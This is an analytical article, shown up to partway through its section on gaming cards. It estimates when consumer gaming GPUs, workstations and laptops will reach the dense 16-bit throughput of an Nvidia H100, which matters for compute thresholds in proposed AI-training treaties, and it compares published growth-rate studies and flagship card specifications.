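# When gaming GPUs, workstations and laptops will match the Nvidia H100

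## The H100 as a unit of computing capacity

The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. AI companies bought it in very large numbers to train and run their models, and researchers and policy writers now use it as a unit of computing capacity. They measure the world's stock of AI hardware in H100s, including chips from other makers, and several proposals to limit AI training also define their limits in H100s.

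Such a limit stays fixed while consumer hardware gets faster with each generation, so a limit that affects almost no private owners today may later cover ordinary machines. The question is roughly when a few dozen gaming cards, workstations or laptops will have the computing capacity of the same number of H100s.

The answer affects how burdensome these limits would be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, that would put every cluster above 16 H100s under monitoring. They defend this threshold partly on the ground that very few individuals own so much computing power. That was a fair description of 2025, but it could change. The draft would let a technical body change the threshold, but the change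 discussed in its notes is a reduction to eight H100s. In an online discussion, one member of the public could accept such controls only for hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the threshold was not fixed at a level that technology would eventually pass.

### The chip and the unit

The unit is based on the SXM version of the H100, a module that sits on a server board and does not fit a desktop computer. Its rated throughput is 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 TFLOP/s. It has 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a maximum power of 700 watts. The chips can come close to that maximum in use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a mean peak of 696 watts in a stress test of H100 SXM chips in the Kestrel supercomputer. Nvidia also sells the H100 NVL, a card for an ordinary expansion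 slot, with a rated throughput about 16 percent lower, so a device could match the NVL version some time before it matched the SXM version.

An *H100-equivalent*, as Scher and colleagues define it, is the computing capacity of one H100 SXM: 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a regulatory score with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the inputs

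MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step contains one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. An H100 does 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit inputs, which makes 989 trillion operations, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. (The same number turns up in the draft treaty with a different meaning. Sixteen H100s together supply 15,824 TFLOP/s, simply because there are sixteen chips in the one calculation and sixteen bits in the other.)

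US export controls also use TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090, one of the control entries for advanced chips. Under the licensing rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, exporters add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in an item, following the technical notes to 3A090.

The H100 dates from 2022 but is still used as a unit of computing capacity, mostly because its use is already widespread. Scher and colleagues call it a precedented measuring stick. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses a server with eight H100s as its baseline because the literature commonly does, although it notes that the chip is nearing the end of its life. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million units when the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.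 Since then, the unit count has become even less tied to the physical H100. According to *AI chips*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

The older chips were still in serious use, though. The think tank IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

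### What a throughput rating counts

The data sheets for a gaming card and an H100 list several numbers for each chip, and these differ by large factors, so comparing the two takes more than reading one number off each sheet. Five terms are enough to tell these numbers apart.

A *matrix operation* is the multiplication of two tables of numbers. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of these operations. One table holds the weights that the model has learned, and the other holds the data passing through it. For each entry of the result, the chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running sum. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by a table of k rows and n columns takes m × n × k of these multiply-and-add steps, or 2mnk operations. The SXM version of the H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for matrix operations (Nvidia, 2022). The chip's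 general-purpose circuits reach 67 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, about a fifteenth of the Tensor Cores' speed on 16-bit numbers.

The *number format* sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Moving from 16 bits (FP16) to 8 (FP8) halves the storage each number needs and doubles an H100's throughput, but makes the results less precise. One of the chip's two 8-bit formats uses three bits for a number's digits and four for its scale, and the other uses two for the digits and five for the scale.

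*Accumulation precision* is the number of bits in which the chip keeps the running sum. It can differ from the format of the inputs, and it matters because rounding errors build up in a long sum. If a chip adds ones together and keeps the total in 16-bit floating point (FP16), the total stops at 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. With a 32-bit total, this happens only at about 16.8 million. A chip may run faster with a 16-bit total, and its maker may advertise that higher rate.

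A *dense* rating counts every operation. A *sparse* rating assumes that two values in every group of four are zero, so the chip can skip them. This doubles the advertised figure, although the chip does no more multiplications. Nvidia's product table lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP16, which is the sparse rating. The definition uses the dense rating, which is half that, or 989 TFLOP/s. The 989 in Nvidia's table is the sparse rating for a different format, TF32.

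*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data that the chip can move to and from its memory per second, and it decides whether the arithmetic circuits have anything to do. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, express this with what engineers call the roofline model:

achievable throughput = min(peak throughput, bandwidth × operations per byte)

The H100 can perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory (989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s). Work that needs fewer operations per byte leaves its arithmetic circuits idle some of the time. When a language model writes text for a single user, it reads each 16-bit weight from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations for two bytes. At one operation per byte, the H100 can reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of its rated peak.

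### The base case

The default comparison, or *base case*, is dense 16-bit matrix throughput with 32-bit sums. It compares like with like because the H100 reaches its 989 TFLOP/s under these conditions, using its Tensor Cores and without skipping zeros. A consumer device has not caught up with the H100 if its higher figure relies on sparsity, shorter number formats or shorter sums, because the H100's figure would also be higher on those terms.

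| Rating of one H100 SXM | TFLOP/s | Multiple of the base case |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose circuits, 32-bit | 67 | 0.07 |
| Tensor Cores, 16-bit, dense (base case) | 989 | 1 |
| Tensor Cores, 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 2 |
| Tensor Cores, 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 2 |
| Tensor Cores, 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 4 |

Nvidia publishes the general-purpose rate and the sparse rates. The dense rates are half the sparse ones, and the last column is calculated by division. The rates in the table differ by up to a factor of 59, even though they all describe the same chip. Comparing a device's rate from one row with the H100's rate from another can therefore make the device appear most of the way to parity, or well past it.

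TPP reduces this problem because it counts only dense rates and multiplies them by the bit length. The H100's 8-bit rate gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, almost the same score as its 16-bit rate. On chips whose rate does not double when the bit length halves, the choice of format changes the date of parity.

Researchers disagree about whether throughput is the right basis for comparison. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties, including memory, matter in training, but argue that operations per second matter more overall. Patel and Singh argue that memory rather than arithmetic is the decisive constraint on hardware for language models. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations.

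The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the limits here concern training. Epoch AI built its index for inference, the running of finished models, and Patel and Singh base their argument mainly on text generation, where the one-operation-per-byte problem arises. The draft treaty sets its training thresholds in total operations, so a cap on operations per second sets a minimum time for reaching them. At half its rated 16-bit speed, one H100 would need about 234 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft begins to require monitoring, and eight would need about 29. Throughput is therefore the natural measure for this purpose, but it is not sufficient, since a chip that cannot hold the model cannot use its speed. Adding a memory requirement can make the projected dates for matching the H100 later.

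Chips also run slower in practice than their rated peak. Scher and colleagues assume that training reaches 50 percent of the peak, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. The base case compares one maker's peak with another's. If consumer devices reach a smaller share of their peak than the H100 does, they will match its rated speed before they match its actual speed.

### A dispute about consumer hardware

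People began to argue openly about the gap between H100s and household machines in autumn 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI and suggests that monitoring might begin for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing) of 2024. This limit is less precise than a count of H100s, but it is nearly equivalent if it refers to the H200, an upgraded H100 that Nvidia released in March 2024 with more memory and the same rated arithmetic speed.

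The book's online supplement argued that such a rule would have few side effects. It said that an H100 costs around $30,000, needs the cooling and power of a data centre, and is tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers, by which it meant consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every PC. A critic in an online forum objected that the supplement should have compared the H100 with gaming cards, because their owners would be the first affected by the prohibition. The critic doubted that the H100 was anywhere near thousands of times faster than those cards.

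The critic was right about this, and someone who had co-written the treaty text and helped write the passage largely conceded it in his reply. He put the gap between an H100 and the top consumer GPUs at probably less than tenfold, and guessed that for most laptops it was between 3 and 300 times. He knew of no good citable work covering a wide range of consumer hardware, but said that people he was mentoring were preparing some and might publish it within a month or two.

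He also defended the comparison with ordinary computers because he cared about how much of a burden the treaty would impose. He said a ban that covered top gaming cards would be "not so bad", but one that covered laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

A gaming card can look equal to the H100 on general-purpose 32-bit speed, the top row of the table above, even though the H100 is much faster in low-precision work and has higher memory bandwidth. Elsewhere in the thread, one participant said that the H100 and the RTX 5080, a gaming card, both deliver about 50 TFLOP/s and that the real difference is memory, 80 GB against 16. The H100 figure looks like its 32-bit rate. The participant soon withdrew part of the claim, having overlooked the H100's low-precision speed and memory bandwidth.

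None of these figures were measured. The range of 3 to 300 mostly reflects ignorance, and the co-author called his own views on what should count as an AI chip weak. Still, the exchange shows why gaming cards, workstations and laptops need separate dates instead of a single one for "consumer hardware". A limit would reach gaming cards before any other consumer product, and the co-author was willing to accept that. He thought the policy would break down if it reached laptops, which are far more numerous and varied. Workstations fall between the two. He expected a treaty to treat the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI as AI chips from the start, and he estimated that they are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips.

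### Why one device is enough

The question speaks of a few dozen devices against a few dozen H100s, but the number drops out. If one device delivers d TFLOP/s, then N of them match N H100s when

N × d ≥ N × 989

and dividing both sides by N leaves d ≥ 989. Two dozen laptops match two dozen H100s exactly when one laptop matches one H100. That point is *H100 parity*, and it is the event to date for each class.

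The number of devices cancels out only when comparing rated totals. H100s in a server exchange data over 900 GB/s links. Laptops lack such links, so a group of them could match the H100s' rated total and still train a large model far more slowly. The number of devices also doesn't cancel out when their total is compared with a fixed limit. If each device has a quarter of an H100's throughput, 32 of them reach a limit of eight H100-equivalents, long before any single device matches an H100.

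When each class of machine will match the H100 depends on the current ratio between their throughputs and how fast that ratio shrinks. A threefold gap closes after 1.6 doublings of throughput, a tenfold gap after 3.3, and a 300-fold gap after 8.2. The forum guess for laptops therefore allows for anything from fewer than two doublings to more than eight. The number of years depends on how long each doubling takes.

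## How growth in chip performance is measured and extrapolated

To turn a gap in throughput into a date, one needs the device's throughput at release, P, and the doubling time of its class, D. If the trend holds, the device's successors deliver P × 2^(t/D) TFLOP/s after t years. Setting this equal to the H100's 989 and solving for t gives

years to parity = D × log2(989 / P)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and D converts it into years.

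The H100 is 4.95 times as fast as a hypothetical device that delivers 200 TFLOP/s, a gap of 2.31 doublings. If throughput in the device's class doubles every 2.3 years, the class reaches parity 5.3 years after the device's release. If it doubles every 3.2 years, parity takes 7.4 years. For a device released in January 2025, that means spring 2030 or spring 2032.

The years to parity are counted from the device's release date because its rating describes the class on that date. Counting from December 2026 would put parity for this device almost two years too late. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but makers release chips in generations. If a class gets a new generation every two years, the first device above 989 TFLOP/s may go on sale up to two years after the formula's date.

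### How errors move the date

Doubling P removes one of the doublings needed to reach parity, so it brings parity forward by one doubling time. At 2.3 years per doubling, a device of 400 TFLOP/s needs 3.0 years and one of 100 TFLOP/s needs 7.6. Mistaking a sparse rating for a dense one doubles P, which makes the predicted date 2.3 years too early. If the rating also assumes 16-bit sums, on a chip that runs twice as fast with them, the date is 4.6 years too early.

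The formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings needed, so an error in the doubling time matters more for slower chips. The two doubling times above differ by 0.9 years, which becomes a difference of 2.1 years over 2.31 doublings. For a hypothetical laptop of 25 TFLOP/s, which needs 5.31 doublings, the difference is 4.8 years (12.2 against 17.0). An accurate rating matters more than an accurate growth rate for a class within one doubling of the H100, but the growth rate has most of the effect on the estimate for a class five doublings away.

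### What the growth studies measured

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) that researchers commonly used in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Their peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, a figure that recurs often in this literature. When Epoch AI resampled the data a thousand times, the doubling time ranged from 2.1 to 2.6 years. In a second dataset of 1,948 mostly ordinary GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021, peak speed was lower but grew at nearly the same rate.

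These trends describe 32-bit operations on a chip's general-purpose circuits, where the H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s. The base case instead uses 16-bit operations on Tensor Cores, for which Epoch AI had data on only eight chips and did not fit a trend.

A later estimate looks closer to the base case. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew by 36 percent a year. A yearly growth rate g converts to a doubling time as follows:

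D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 36 percent a year gives a doubling time of 2.25 years, which Rahman rounds to 2.3. But he treats the gains from Tensor Cores as additional to the trend, so this isn't quite a base-case rate either. The data table that Epoch AI now publishes with the estimate is also inconsistent about Tensor Cores. Its 16-bit series lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s, the speed of its general-purpose circuits, but the newer B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s, its Tensor Core speed.

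The best evidence on ordinary graphics cards comes from a 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. Its main subject was 32-bit performance per dollar, which doubled every 2.46 years. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.51 years. The fastest cards of each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.69 years.

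For the 91 cards with 16-bit figures, the study estimates a doubling time of 2.91 years, with an interval of 1.94 to 5.83 years. Across that interval, the hypothetical 200 TFLOP/s device would take between 4.5 and 13.4 years to reach parity, so the estimate does little to narrow down the date.

The three estimates near 2.3 years rely on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent estimates would be. The sets of 470 and 1,948 GPUs both draw on the same earlier collection of GPU data, and Rahman's accelerators include many of the chips in the 2023 study. The agreement mainly shows that the result holds across different samples from a common pool.

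Data-centre chips have improved much faster when measured by dense 16-bit throughput. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that this throughput doubled every 1.43 years across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, or every 1.32 years for the best chip of each year. At the 1.43-year rate, the invented device would need only 3.3 years to match the H100.

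Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from how the two groups treat Tensor Cores. Epoch AI keeps them in a separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues always use the speed of the fastest circuits on the chip, and for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, they use the 32-bit speed. Their trend line therefore includes the gains from 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

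They defend this choice by pointing out that the different circuits compete for space on the chip, so a maker can give up one kind to get more of another. This seems right as a description of the past, but it is less suitable for forecasting a device that already has matrix circuits, because the jump is already included in that device's starting value and won't happen again. The best chips went through about 13.6 doublings in 18 years, at 1.32 years each. As a rough correction, a tenfold jump accounts for 3.3 of those doublings, so the remaining 10.3 took about 1.75 years each.

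Del Sozzo and colleagues also report a much lower rate from Baily and others, who studied AMD and Nvidia GPUs for laptops, desktops, workstations and data centres together. Baily's group found that throughput grew by 23 percent a year, doubling every 3.35 years. This figure probably understates the growth in AI throughput, because the group used 32-bit speeds and left out matrix circuits, but it includes the kinds of machine that the faster estimate excludes.

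Epoch AI's newer data do not settle the matter. Its *Machine learning hardware* database, updated on 19 November 2026, gives specifications for more than 180 accelerators but no headline growth rate. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an Epoch AI overview updated a day earlier, draws on the database and puts growth in raw machine-learning performance at roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015, a doubling about every 1.5 years. The overview does not specify a number format for this figure, and it adds that chip designers had already captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. A rate that includes those gains is therefore a doubtful guide to the next ten years.

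| Study | Sample | Speed measured | Doubling time (years) | Years to parity from 200 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit, fastest circuits | 1.43 | 3.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 overview | AI accelerators since 2015 | Machine-learning performance, format not specified | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rahman | AI accelerators, some consumer cards | 16-bit, Tensor Core gains counted separately | 2.3 | 5.3 |
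| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 accelerators, some consumer cards | 32-bit, general-purpose | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, many of them consumer cards | 32-bit, general-purpose | 2.31 | 5.3 |
| Baily and others | GPUs of all classes, including laptops | 32-bit, general-purpose | 3.35 | 7.7 |

The last column uses the formula above. The choice of study alone changes the parity date for the same device by more than four years.

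The table omits Epoch AI's most prominent recent figure because it measures performance per dollar. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar had grown by 49 percent a year since 2023 (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI measured the performance of 24 data-centre chips in TPP and weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. *Trends in AI*, its dashboard from November 2026, repeats this rate and gives no separate rate for speed per chip.

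This estimate measures the performance the average dollar bought, so it can rise when buyers switch to an existing chip. It is also sensitive to the period it covers, which is only twelve quarters with one big change of generation. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. This makes the estimate a weak basis for projecting growth into the 2030s.

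### Why consumer devices may follow a different trend

Most of these samples include consumer cards, but few where the base case depends on them. Epoch AI includes a chip in its database if someone used it to train a notable model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly built it for machine learning. Gaming cards therefore qualify when researchers happen to have trained notable models on them.

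The table behind the 16-bit estimate includes GeForce gaming cards from 2008 onwards, several Quadro workstation cards and AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Its newest GeForce card dates from February 2023, and it has no laptop chips. About 60 entries list a 16-bit speed for Tensor Cores or an equivalent, and only three of those are gaming cards.

Del Sozzo and colleagues excluded consumer products to avoid variation from graphics and display features, and because they expected new designs to appear first in expensive chips. Both reasons make sense for a study of the technical frontier, but they also mean that its result cannot be applied directly to a household machine.

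One obstacle to transferring it is the limit on chip size. A *die* is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the machines that print the most advanced chips cannot make one larger than 858 square millimetres. Data-centre GPUs are already near this limit. Nvidia got around this limit with Blackwell in 2024 by joining two dies in one package, which software treats as a single GPU.

In Epoch AI's table, Tensor Core throughput rises from 120 TFLOP/s for the V100 in June 2017 to 2,500 for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, in August 2025, doubling every 1.9 years. Counting only one of the B300's two dies lengthens the doubling time to 2.4 years. The gap between growth per chip and growth per die is even wider after the H100. Almost three years later, the B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's throughput, but each of its dies has only about 26 percent more. A gaming card or laptop with a single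 die gets only the improvement per die, unless its maker also starts to combine several.

Data-centre chips have also been able to use more power. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best chip of 2007 drew 171 watts, and its best chip of 2025 drew 1,100 watts. No laptop can increase its power draw that much, and even a desktop card is limited by an ordinary power supply and a fan. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) reports that the average die area of Nvidia's workstation cards grew linearly between 2013 and 2025, while their power consumption rose only slightly.

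Launch prices of the best data-centre chips rose by 22.7 percent a year, so part of the gain in speed came from buyers paying for more silicon and better memory. Household budgets have not grown that fast. If a class of device keeps the same price, its throughput grows only as fast as throughput per dollar. For all the data-centre chips with known prices, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit throughput per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.0 years instead of 1.43. The difference accounts for about two thirds of the gap between their 1.43 years and Epoch AI's 2.3.

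New number formats and matrix circuits gave both kinds of chip one-off gains that a fitted trend can mistake for steady growth.

Consumer devices do not necessarily improve more slowly. In the 2022 study, the typical GPU doubled its speed every 2.31 years, against 2.69 years for the record-holders, possibly because cards below the frontier had more room to catch up. Makers could also devote more of a consumer die to matrix circuits. Still, a doubling time of 1.4 years is a poor default for machines that cannot add a second die and a few hundred watts, or raise their price by 22.7 percent every year.

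### Whether the trend can continue

The formula assumes that D stays constant, which physical limits will eventually prevent. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when. It relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 to two features, the number of cores and the size of the transistors. On logarithmic scales, these features explain 95 percent of the variation in speed.

The researchers then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, so the researchers set a minimum of 0.7 nanometres and assumed that the actual limit probably lies below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of the same size can gain cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. No GPU in the dataset used fewer than about 600,000 transistors per core, and the researchers assumed a limit near that number. Simulated chips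 stop getting faster once they reach both limits.

In a thousand simulations of top GPUs, the median date for reaching the limit on transistor size was about 2030, and for the limit on cores it was about 2033. Progress levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s.

That range refers to 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores, so whether a device within it could match the H100 in the base case depends on how much faster its matrix circuits are than its general-purpose ones. If they are eight times as fast, roughly the average that Epoch AI found for AI chips in 2023, the device needs only 124 TFLOP/s of general-purpose speed to reach the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, which is close to the bottom of the range. If they are only twice as fast, it needs about 495 TFLOP/s, which is near the middle. The model therefore does not rule out parity, though it could for devices with weak matrix circuits.

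Chips have already entered the predicted range. Epoch AI's later table lists AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, at 160 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That does not refute the model, because the MI300X combines several dies and the model assumes GPUs of about the present size. The model also leaves out three-dimensional stacking. These omissions make its ceiling too low for data-centre packages, but they matter less for a laptop with one die. However, the model also assumes that transistors will keep shrinking at their historical pace until they reach the limit, and the researchers mention that rising research costs could slow the shrinking before then.

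They also ran the model for the median GPU, and it predicted that the two limits would be reached later, around 2034 and 2039. They trusted this version less because it implies that ordinary GPUs would eventually become faster than the best ones ever will.

Growth could also slow gradually instead of stopping. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether data centres could do the computing for self-driving cars, uses a growth rate r that declines over time:

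r(t) = r∞ + (r0 − r∞) × e^(−λ(t − t0))

Here r0 is the growth rate in the starting year t0, r∞ is the rate at which growth eventually settles, and λ sets how quickly it gets there. The study projects a sevenfold increase over the 2025 B300 by 2030 and a 56-fold increase by 2040. That is a doubling every 1.8 years until 2030 and every 3.3 years from 2030 to 2040.

The starting point of that projection is uncertain. The study derives growth of 64 percent a year since 2020 from a B300 figure of 3,750 TFLOP/s, but Epoch AI's figure of 2,500 gives 52 percent. Still, a gradual slowdown seems more plausible than a constant rate followed by a sudden halt, and it affects distant dates most. Successors to the 200 TFLOP/s device from 2025 match the H100 around 2030, before most of the slowdown. If the 25 TFLOP/s laptop came out in the same month, its successors would match the H100 in 2037 at a constant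 2.3 years per doubling. Both limits in the model for top GPUs have probably taken effect by then, so 2037 is better read as an early date than as a central estimate.

### The objection that trend lines no longer work

Two hardware researchers raised a broader objection in an online forum in 2026, arguing that trend lines worked when nearly all AI chips were GPUs or closely related designs, which improved in similar ways. Since then, designers have built chips that keep all their memory on the die, one that covers an entire wafer, and others with a particular type of AI model built into the circuits. Each design has a different bottleneck, so a single trend line fitted to all of them may not predict any of them well.

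They also pointed out that an operation no longer represents the same amount of work on every chip, and that peak ratings don't show how much of a chip's speed its users get. By their account, well-optimised work typically uses 35 to 50 percent of the peak, and less optimised work as little as 10 to 20 percent. Finally, they expect AI tools to shorten the design process, which would change how fast all later chips improve.

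The point about diversity is convincing for data centres, where these unusual chips are in use or development, though the two researchers expect GPUs to remain dominant there until 2028. It is less convincing for gaming cards and workstations, which still use GPUs from very few makers. It applies more to laptops, because many now contain a separate AI processor whose advertised speed follows different conventions from a graphics card's.

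The gap between peak and actual speed is easier to deal with, since it can go into the formula. If an H100 sustains a fraction u of its peak and a consumer device sustains a fraction v, parity in actual speed comes later than parity in rated speed by

delay = D × log2(u / v)

The delay is zero when the H100 and the device reach the same fraction of their rated performance, and one full doubling time if the H100 reaches 40 percent and the device 20 percent. This delay would not matter under a rule that counts rated operations, so the rated date still determines who falls under such a limit.

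Faster chip design is harder to include because there is no trend data yet from which to estimate its effect. Designing a chip now takes about 18 months, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has said he expects AI to cut this to weeks. That could bring parity forward, but the chips would still have to be manufactured, and faster design does not make transistors smaller. The dates here assume that the effect is small, which may turn out to be wrong.

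### The two rates used for the projections

The projections for each class use two rates. One is a shared doubling time of 2.3 years, which comes from samples that include many ordinary cards and largely leaves out the one-off jump from Tensor Cores. It lies between the 1.43 years for data-centre chips and the 3.35 years for the broadest mix of machines. Its main weakness is that nobody measured it on the consumer devices in the base case. Applying it to them assumes that matrix circuits will improve about as fast as general-purpose circuits did.

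The other is each class's own rate, fitted to the base-case throughput of successive devices. With two devices, released at times t1 and t2, the calculation is

D = (t2 − t1) / log2(P2 / P1)

With more devices, a straight line through the logarithms of their throughputs does the same job.

The growth rate of a class's own devices is the most relevant one for that class, but it is usually based on only a few releases. Suppose a class went from 100 to 240 TFLOP/s in four years. Its doubling time is then 3.2 years, and it would match the H100 in 6.5 years. If the newer device were rated 10 percent higher, the doubling time would be 2.9 years and the class would match the H100 in 5.4 years. Because one unusually strong or weak generation can move the date by a year, the common rate remains useful even for a class with its own data.

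## Gaming graphics cards

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has about a fifth of an H100's throughput in the base case. If its successors double that throughput every 2.3 years, they will match the H100 in spring 2030. At the slower pace of Nvidia's gaming flagships since 2018, they will match it around the beginning of 2032. The later date is more likely because the next generation will probably not arrive before 2028 and would need an unprecedented gain to match the H100.

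### Four generations of flagship cards

Nvidia has put Tensor Cores in its GeForce gaming cards since 2018, so the base case applies to four generations. The table shows the fastest gaming card Nvidia offered at the start of each generation.

| Card | Release | Base-case throughput (TFLOP/s) | Share of an H100 | Maximum power (W) | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 56.9 | 6% | 260 | $1,199 |
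| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 71.2 | 7% | 350 | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 165.2 | 17% | 450 | $1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 209.5 | 21% | 575 | $1,999 |

The throughput and power figures come from Nvidia's white papers on the 40 series and the 50 series, and the shares are calculated from them. Both papers list many rates for each card. The highest rate for the 5090 is 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is a sparse rating for 4-bit numbers and 16 times the base-case figure.

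The 2080 Ti has two base-case ratings. *Rtx 2080 ti*, a data sheet from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, gives 53.8 TFLOP/s for the standard card and 56.9 for the Founders Edition, a slightly faster version that Nvidia sold itself. The table uses the Founders Edition rating.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in gaming cards, is close behind on this measure. It rates its Radeon RX 9070 XT, released in March 2025 at $599, at about 195 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit matrix operations. If that rate also holds with 32-bit sums, the card has 93 percent of the 5090's base-case throughput at less than a third of the 5090's launch price. The gap in throughput is this small largely because GeForce cards run at half speed when they keep 32-bit sums. At 2.3 years per doubling, AMD's cards would match the H100 in summer 2030, a few months after Nvidia's.

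### Where the gains came from

The flagships became 3.7 times as fast in 6.4 years, but most of that gain came with the 4090. The 3090 was 25 percent faster than the 2080 Ti, the 4090 was 2.3 times as fast as the 3090, and the 5090 was 27 percent faster than the 4090.

The core counts and clock speeds in the white papers explain these steps. For the last three cards, a short formula reproduces the base-case rating:

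throughput = Tensor Cores × clock speed × 128

The 5090 has 680 Tensor Cores, each performing 128 operations per cycle at 2.407 billion cycles per second. Together they perform 680 × 128 × 2.407 billion operations per second, or 209.5 TFLOP/s. The number of operations per core per cycle has not changed since 2020, so all the growth since then has come from more cores and faster clocks.

The 4090 has 56 percent more cores than the 3090 and a 49 percent faster clock. For the 4090, Nvidia moved production from Samsung's 8-nanometre process to TSMC's 4N process, which fitted 2.8 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The 5090 also uses 4N. It has 33 percent more cores than the 4090, but its die is 23 percent larger, its maximum power is 28 percent higher and its clock is slightly slower. Its throughput per watt is about 1 percent lower.

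Rising power use is a problem for any projection of this trend. Throughput per watt rose by only two thirds between 2018 and 2025, and the rest of the growth in throughput came from raising the power limit from 260 to 575 watts. If power kept rising at the same pace until 2032, the flagship would draw nearly 1,400 watts. That is about as much as an ordinary American household circuit can supply continuously, and the rest of the computer would need power too.

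However, Nvidia could have built a more efficient gaming card, much closer to the H100, with the manufacturing technology it already had. The H100 delivers nearly four times as much base-case throughput per watt as the 5090, although TSMC makes both chips on its 4N process. The 5090's chip design has more transistors, 92 billion against 80 billion. The 5090 also has more Tensor Cores, 680 against 528, but each of the H100's delivers about six times as much throughput.

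Nvidia has little commercial reason to make gaming cards that match the H100. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argues that GPU makers generally want their consumer cards to be less useful for large AI workloads, so that companies buy the more expensive data-centre chips. It adds that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. When gaming cards will match the H100 therefore depends at least as much on Nvidia's product decisions as on progress in manufacturing.

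IAPS also estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards can fall further behind the data-centre chips of the same year and still overtake the H100.

### The parity date on a smooth curve

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four throughputs gives a doubling time of 3.1 years. The fit uses exact launch dates for the last two cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* gives 12 October 2022 for the 4090, and The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives 30 January 2025 for the 5090.

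The 5090 is 2.24 doublings short of the H100, because log2(989 / 209.5) = 2.24. The two rates then give these dates:

- 2.3 years per doubling: 2.3 × 2.24 = 5.1 years after January 2025, or spring 2030
- 3.1 years per doubling: 3.1 × 2.24 = 6.9 years, or about the beginning of 2032

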